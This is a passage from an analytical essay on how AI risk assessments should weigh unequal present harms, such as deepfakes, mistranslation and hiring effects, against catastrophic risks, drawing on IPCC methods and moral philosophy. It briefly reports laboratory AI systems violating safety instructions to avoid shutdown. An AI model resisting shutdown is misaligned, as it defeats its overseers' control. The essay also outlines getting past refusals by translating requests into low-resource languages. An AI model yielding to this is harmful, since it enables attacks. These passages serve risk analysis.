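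Current documents classify this evidence differently. Bengio and colleagues list it under systemic risks, as a labour-market effect. The UN panel puts it beside the Danish result, as a difference between institutions, rather than in its passage on distributional harms. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the harm would not count as a catastrophic risk however many people it affected, because thousands of separate hiring decisions are not a single incident and a missed job is neither an injury nor property damage.

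### Sexual deepfakes

Harm to women and children from sexual deepfakes is easier to attribute to AI. A deepfake is an image, recording or video that someone has made or altered with AI to look real. The UN panel cites an estimate that people have turned pictures of 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South into sexualised deepfakes. Those countries have fewer than 1 billion people in total, so the victims are more than 0.12% of their population and a considerably larger share of their children. They are about 0.015% of the world's 8 billion people.

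The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of abuse in 2025. This figure isn't comparable with the 1.2 million, which counts children, because it counts files that one organisation examined. An offender can make hundreds of files from pictures of one child, and a single file can circulate for years. Victims may not know that a deepfake of them exists, so any count that relies on their reports will miss some victims. Bengio and colleagues say that such abuse is well documented but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited.

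According to the panel, 99% of deepfake videos target girls and women, though this presumably refers to sexual videos, since the panel also describes many deepfakes of politicians. Researchers found 82 deepfakes impersonating public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024, and people have used cloned voices to discourage voters or discredit candidates. Political deepfakes threaten a whole electorate, unlike sexual ones, which mainly harm the person shown.

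The two kinds of harm can overlap. Some attackers target female journalists, and the panel warns that this can discourage women from taking part in public life. If a reporter stops covering corruption because someone has circulated a fake sexual video of her, her readers lose her reporting on it, but a count of victims would include only her.

Developers can limit what their own services produce, but they have little control over models that anyone can download. The panel notes that offenders can retrain open models on images of abuse, and that developers can't withdraw a model after releasing it openly.

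As with the hiring decisions, the number of victims doesn't make sexual deepfakes a catastrophic risk under the state laws. Each image is a separate incident, and a person usually directs the model, so the provision about conduct without human oversight wouldn't apply. Prosecutors can still use other laws against people who make deepfakes. But a developer that assessed catastrophic risk strictly by the state definition would have no reason to count the 1.2 million children.

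### Weaker safeguards in less-used languages

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the United Nations panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. Safeguards may also be a poor fit for local crime. A fraud in East Africa, for example, might use a local language and mobile money, which people there use to pay by phone.

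Ordinary mistakes can be dangerous too. Tigrinya has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation into or from Tigrinya has confused smallpox with syphilis and gonorrhoea with diabetes. In one case, a message telling a patient that they had received intravenous antibiotics was mistranslated to say "intravenous insecticides". Clinics without a doctor who speaks both languages have more need of the software and are less likely to catch such errors.

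An average across all users would hardly show this. Suppose a model gave unsafe answers to 1% of requests in English and 10% of requests in Tigrinya, and that 99% of requests were in English and the rest in Tigrinya. The overall rate would be 1.09%. A developer that measured only this rate would see almost no difference from a model with a 1% rate in both languages, although Tigrinya speakers would face ten times the risk that English speakers did.

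These rates are invented because the panel gives the direction of the difference but not its size. It doesn't estimate how many patients mistranslation has harmed or how many more unsafe answers speakers of each language receive.

A model that is less likely to refuse harmful requests in a particular language can also endanger people who don't speak it. Someone in London who wanted instructions for an attack could translate the request into that language, then translate the answer back. The weakness could therefore contribute to much larger harm, including the kind of attack that the state laws are meant to prevent. So even a developer that cares only about catastrophes has a reason to test languages with few speakers.

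Better design can reduce the problem. Health workers in Rwanda responded positively to an AI tool that translated to and from Kinyarwanda, and studies in Kenya found that similar support in English improved outcomes for patients. But people had adapted these tools to local clinics. The panel concludes that AI isn't ready for high-stakes use in a language until developers have adapted and tested it in that language. Recent studies suggest that the performance gap between dominant and less-used languages is not narrowing. The panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 of the world's more than 7,000 languages already have enough speakers, data and digital infrastructure for AI to serve them properly.

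Part of the difficulty is that researchers mostly study AI in rich countries and in English. The economic evidence is also skewed towards large firms and formal jobs, and the panel warns that policies based on it may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live. Disclosure rules will help only a little. From January 2027, the RAISE Act will require developers to list the languages each new frontier model supports, but not to publish safety results for each language.

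## How should an AI assessment weigh harms to some against harms to all?

An AI assessment could follow the IPCC in reporting unequal harm and total harm separately, but it couldn't simply copy the burning embers diagram, because AI has no common scale like temperature. The assessment would also need its own category for catastrophe and a different rule of evidence. Readers would still have to decide how much a near-certain harm to a few people matters compared with a small chance of disaster for everyone.

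Nobody seems to have published a version of the reasons for concern or the burning embers for AI. The closest proposal, from an expert workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), is for an institution. Participants saw the appeal of a body like the IPCC that would compare independently developed risk models and publish a central view.

### What carries over from climate assessment

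Marbaix and colleagues could compare more than a hundred embers because all of them show how risk changes with warming. Scientists can measure warming, and it drives heat deaths, crop losses and rising seas.

Each measure available for AI suits only some harms. New York's law uses the computing power that goes into training a model, but two models trained with the same amount can differ in their abilities and safeguards. Another measure is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, which doubled every four to seven months for certain software tasks in a study cited by the United Nations panel. Task length might track the danger of automated cyberattacks, but it is a poor guide to the danger of sexual deepfakes. Offenders can already make those with models that are far from the most capable, so the number of people with access matters more. The panel argues that evaluators should examine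 a whole system in use, including its tools, surroundings and users, rather than the model alone.

An assessment could instead rate every kind of harm under a few scenarios, each with a stated level of capability, adoption and safeguards. Readers could then compare harms within one scenario, much as they compare the embers at 2°C. They couldn't identify a single danger point, because the scenarios couldn't be ordered on one scale the way temperatures can.

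The IPCC's categories are easier to apply to AI than its temperature axis. The IPCC separates aggregate impacts from large-scale singular events, but discussions of AI often don't, so "harm to humanity" can mean either a sum of many losses or a single catastrophe. Suppose that faulty medical software killed 800,000 people a year around the world for a century. The total would be 80 million deaths, the same as from an engineered pandemic that killed 80 million people in one year. But the pandemic would overwhelm hospitals and governments, and nobody could correct the mistake along the way.

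The rule of detection and attribution is poorly suited to AI risk, because an unprecedented catastrophe can't be detected or attributed before it happens. The IPCC can rate a risk as high from projections, but those draw on well-tested physics and a long record of observations. Evidence about losing control of AI is more indirect. The UN panel reports that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. That shows the behaviour can occur, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use or whether it could lead to disaster.

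Bengio and colleagues, like the panel, describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or act too late if they wait for conclusive data. An assessment could ease the problem by rating the severity of a harm separately from the evidence for it. Sexual deepfakes would then appear as a well-documented harm, and loss of control as a possible harm that is much more severe but has weaker evidence. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends describing the knowledge behind each estimate and how strong that knowledge is.

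### Present harms, extinction and a path between them

People who want more attention for present harms often object to talk of extinction. In 2023 a *Nature* editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" criticized "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk as unconstructive. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that disputes the editorial, describes similar criticism in the *Washington Post*, which called the risk purely hypothetical.

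Critics also ask whose future the warnings are about. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* quotes earlier work by one of its authors, which accuses wealthy parties in the global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". The paper questions whether existential risk should rank first, though it doesn't dismiss that risk. It also criticizes the usual list of immediate harms as a poor description of what AI could do in the global South.

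Leading AI scientists and company heads signed the best-known statement on the other side in May 2023. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't say that preventing extinction should come before preventing fraud or discrimination.

Longtermists go further and hold that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Their recent arguments appeal to the "astronomical scale" of that future, as Tarsney and Thomas (2020) call it in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. If the population stays at 8 billion and people live for 80 years each, about 100 million people are born every year, or 100 trillion over a million years. On these figures, cutting the chance of extinction this century by one in a million would be worth 100 million future lives in expectation, far more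 than almost any policy against present harms could save.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that calculations of this kind treat a cut in one period's risk as if it lowered the risk across all of history, ignore the other dangers that would remain, and neglect how populations change. The remaining dangers alone can greatly reduce the estimated value of the cut. If each later century carried a 20% risk of extinction, humanity could expect to last about five more centuries, with some 50 billion births. The same one-in-a-million cut would then be worth about 50,000 lives. So believing that the future is very dangerous can weaken the longtermist case for preventing any one catastrophe, unless the prevention also makes later centuries safer.

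The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh rejects the choice between present and existential harm. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to catastrophe. On the decisive route, a superintelligent system abruptly destroys or permanently cripples humanity. The philosopher Toby Ord had this kind of event in mind when he described an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". On the accumulative route, "the build-up of a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions over time" weakens society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

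Her main illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals can get into power grids through household devices. Surveillance has eroded trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Unstable markets crash and riots spread. Governments busy with crises at home can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society without the earlier harms might have survived the same attack.

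Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and gives the spread and economic effects of COVID-19 as an example. The pandemic shows how fast a local crisis can become global, but the world recovered, and connections between countries also helped to distribute vaccines. The 2040 scenario shows that a path to global collapse is conceivable, but includes no estimate of how likely it is.

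She responds to the complaint that the accumulative route is too complex to predict by arguing that the complexity is a reason to monitor how harms interact and to look for early warning signs. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make the more modest and easier to accept claim that the harms of existing AI may worsen other existential risks, in addition to the damage they do now.

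If either argument is right, an assessor has two reasons to count some present harms. They hurt the victims, and they reduce society's ability to cope. The second reason doesn't apply equally to every group. Political disinformation might weaken a whole country, but a mistranslation that kills a patient in Eritrea probably wouldn't bring civilisation any closer to collapse. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that some social risks have no existential implications. An assessment that counted present harms only as steps towards catastrophe would therefore overlook some of the people a distributional category is meant to protect.

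### Does talk of extinction distract people?

The claim that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms can be tested, at least for the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

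The treatment groups read five news headlines with short introductions about the existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could cause and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

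Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the first experiment, they made people rate AI as more capable of causing these harms too, by 0.18 points. Every group in the third experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

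The best evidence for distraction came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In the larger third experiment, ratings were 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

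These results count against the idea that alarming headlines make people forget present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, goes further and argues that people concerned about one danger are generally concerned about others too. But the participants came from two rich countries, read five headlines once and answered straight afterwards. They could also rate everything highly, whereas a research funder with a fixed budget or a minister with time for only a few bills has to choose.

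*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, concluding that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. To test that, researchers would have to follow grants, staff and laws over several years. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate shouldn't be "either-or", which is reasonable but doesn't help someone decide how to divide a budget.

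Talking about nearby harms may also win more public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. That doesn't necessarily mean these harms are worse than others. The researchers work for campaign and policy groups, so they have a practical interest in which messages succeed.

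Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated the impact of existential and immediate harms roughly equally, although the existential harms included the possible end of humanity. They may have treated the top of the scale as "very bad". An assessor couldn't use ratings like these to decide how many cases of discrimination are as bad as one death.

### Two policies

To make the moral disagreement more precise, suppose a government can afford only one of two policies that cost the same. Policy A would prevent 5,000 deaths in a group of one million people, such as speakers of one language who depend on faulty medical software. Without the policy, those deaths are certain, though nobody knows which members would die. Policy B would cut the chance of an AI-assisted attack by 0.01 percentage points. The attack would kill 80 million of the world's 8 billion people.

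| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| People protected | 1 million | 8 billion |
| Lives saved in expectation | 5,000 | 8,000 |
| Cut in each person's risk of death | 0.5 percentage points (1 in 200) | 1 in 1 million |
| Chance that the policy saves anyone | 100% | 0.01% |

Someone who counts every life equally and adds up the expected deaths would choose B. Someone who gives priority to the worse off might choose A if the group is poor or has little access to healthcare. They would have to give a death in the group more than 1.6 times the weight of an average death from the attack. But an attack might also mainly harm people in poor countries, who would have a similar claim to priority.

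People who think tiny claims can't add up to outweigh serious ones have a stronger reason to choose A. Before anyone knows the outcome, each member of the group stands to gain 5,000 times as much from A as any individual does from B. If a one-in-a-million benefit is too small to count against a one-in-200 benefit, it doesn't matter that 8 billion people would receive it.

Judging by outcomes instead doesn't necessarily justify B. The people who would die in the attack have as strong a claim to help as anyone could have, but B has only a 0.01% chance of saving them. In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, Curran (2022) argues that efforts to reduce catastrophic risk typically leave future people with very weak claims to help, whether we judge before or after the outcome. According to a *Summary* of the paper, her argument depends on this uncertainty and doesn't treat future lives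 as less valuable.

The choice changes if the attack would kill everyone. B would then save 800,000 lives in expectation, 160 times as many as A, even without counting future generations. Each person's risk would fall by 1 in 10,000, which is one-fiftieth of the benefit A gives each member of the group, compared with one five-thousandth in the original example. Someone who rejects tiny claims might think this one large enough to count. In the original example, 99% of humanity survives and could probably recover, so someone who gives priority only to preventing extinction has no special reason to prefer B.

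Dislike of risk can support either policy. An official who wants to be sure of saving somebody would choose A, while one who most wants to avoid the worst outcome would choose B, because 80 million deaths at once may be more than 16,000 times as bad as 5,000 deaths.

Another question is whose attitude to risk should count. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen, 2022) examines the idea that when we choose for others, we should follow their attitude to risk if we know it and otherwise be cautious. Some philosophers have argued that this caution weakens the case for preventing extinction, because humanity's survival carries serious risks of its own.

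### How doubt about B's probability matters

B saves more lives than A only if it cuts the chance of the attack by more than 0.00625 percentage points, which is five-eighths of the estimated cut. If the true cut is smaller, A is better even by a simple count of lives. Hardly anyone would claim to know an AI policy's effect on a catastrophe that precisely.

An assessor could give a range instead. If the cut were between 0.001 and 0.05 percentage points, B would save between 800 and 40,000 lives in expectation. A range shows the uncertainty better than a single figure, but this one includes values that favour each policy.

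The estimate might also rest on a mistaken argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert's probability for an event, X, assumes that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has to include the chance that it isn't:

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

The same reasoning applies to a policy's effect. If there is a 60% chance that the case for B is sound, and B would otherwise do nothing, B saves an expected 4,800 lives, so A is slightly better.

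But B could still have an effect even if the argument for it is flawed. Suppose the argument has a 90% chance of being sound. If it is flawed, B might cut the risk by 0.05 percentage points, which would raise the expected number of lives saved to 11,200. Or B might increase the risk by 0.05 points, perhaps by driving dangerous research into secret laboratories. The expected number would then fall to 3,200.

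Allowing for mistakes in experts' calculations can also raise the estimated chance of catastrophe. Ord and colleagues used risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case. If a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation is wrong, the one-in-a-billion figure offers very little reassurance. A government therefore can't treat a small probability as zero just because the evidence is weak.

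This doubt also matters outside AI policy. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that if arguments for AI catastrophe are weaker than many longtermists think, work on poverty, global health or climate change becomes relatively more attractive. The estimate for A deserves the same scrutiny, since nobody has counted the deaths from faulty translation. The example makes those 5,000 deaths certain only to isolate the effect of doubt about B.

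### Four ways to design an assessment

One design would combine everything in a weighted index. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) adapts a standard definition from safety engineering, in which risk combines the likelihood of an event with the severity of its outcome. This has no place for who suffers the harm, so an index would need an additional weight, w:

Index = Σ wᵢ × pᵢ × sᵢ

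Here pᵢ is the likelihood of harm i and sᵢ is its severity. If the weights are equal and severity is measured in deaths, A would lower the index by 5,000 and B by 8,000. An index makes trade-offs explicit and lets a government test how different weights would change its decision.

However, one uncertain number can dominate the index. In an older survey of machine-learning researchers, which Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median respondent gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as extinction. A 5% chance of 8 billion deaths gives 400 million expected deaths, while a 0.5% chance gives 40 million. Even if an index counted each of the 1.2 million children in sexual deepfakes as heavily as a death, they would add only 1.2 million, compared with the 360 million difference between those two guesses.

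Under a second design, an assessor would report each kind of concern separately, as the IPCC does. The assessor would put Policy A under unequal harm, Policy B under catastrophe, and the worldwide sum of ordinary harms in a third category. Gains for one group couldn't hide losses to another, and readers with different moral views could find the evidence they need. But the government couldn't tell from separate reports which policy to fund, and a company could advertise its good rating in one category while ignoring a bad one in another.

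An assessment with separate categories can also miss harms that build on one another. Kasirzadeh calls this "the risk fragmentation problem" and warns that dangers can accumulate unnoticed. She proposes a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. A report with separate categories would need at least one chapter on how the harms interact.

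An assessment could also guarantee every group a minimum level of protection. Suppose no group could be exposed to an additional risk of death above 0.1% a year. If the 5,000 deaths would occur within a year, the group in Policy A faces a risk of 0.5%, and the government would have to act however much everyone else gained from the software. This resembles the idea of basic rights, and it protects small groups whose losses would hardly change a global total.

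The result depends on how assessors divide people into groups. If they counted the million people as part of a national population of 100 million, the average risk would fall to 0.005% and the problem would seem to disappear. A limit on individual risk can also permit enormous disasters. If the attack had a 1% chance of happening in a given year and would kill 1% of humanity, each person's risk would be only 0.01%, well within the limit, but the expected number of deaths that year would be 800,000.

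The fourth design would give catastrophe priority. Societies often improve safety by learning from accidents, but humanity couldn't learn from its own extinction. It is hard to know when to stop, though, because a strict rule would fund B before A and then keep funding small cuts in catastrophic risk for as long as any were available. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses keeping the chance of catastrophe below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one in a quadrillion, and concedes that some cost-benefit analyses would find this too strict. Nobody could show that an AI system met such a standard. Avoiding risk also has downsides, including the loss of discoveries that might have saved lives.

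Separate reporting is the best starting point for an international assessment, because its readers disagree about the principles that an index or a priority rule would have to assume. It should include the number of people affected, the risk to each person and the strength of the evidence, so that a government can build its own index for a particular budget. Minimum protection would work well as an additional check, provided assessors look for the worst-affected groups and don't rely on national averages. A government that can fund only one policy will still need to assign weights to the harms.

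### Who should choose the weights?

How to weigh these harms is a value judgment, which the IPCC leaves to policymakers. The UN's AI panel has a similar mandate, to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Experts can still influence the result through the harms they choose to study. The panel reports that 88% of leading AI researchers are male, while nearly all the deepfake videos it describes target girls and women.

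Elected governments have a better claim to make moral choices for their own citizens. A worldwide assessment is harder because AI development is concentrated in a few countries. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. If each government chose its own weights, the choices of the United States and China would have far more effect than the rest.

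Governments may also interfere with the evidence. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the IPCC's reliance on consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer cautious estimates, and the climate has changed faster than its reports implied. A similar body for AI would also face pressure from developers, who have strong commercial reasons to make their systems look safe. The workshop participants saw no easy way to protect such a body without losing the legitimacy that comes from broad participation.

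Affected groups know about harms that outsiders miss. Small island states had to press for the 1.5°C goal themselves, and Tigrinya speakers can judge better than a developer in California which translation errors are dangerous. Affected groups have the clearest role in setting minimum protections, which depend on what a group can reasonably be expected to bear. Their role is less clear for Policy B, which affects everyone alive, and future generations can't take part. A group that would benefit from Policy A also has an interest in weights that favour it.

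Scientists could publish the estimates and show how the ranking of policies changes under several sets of weights, including weights proposed by the affected groups. Governments would then choose a set and publicly explain why. A minister who preferred B would have to tell the group's million members that the government had left 5,000 of them to die for a 0.01% chance of preventing the attack, while one who preferred A would have to defend accepting a slightly higher risk for 8 billion people, most of whom had no vote in the decision.
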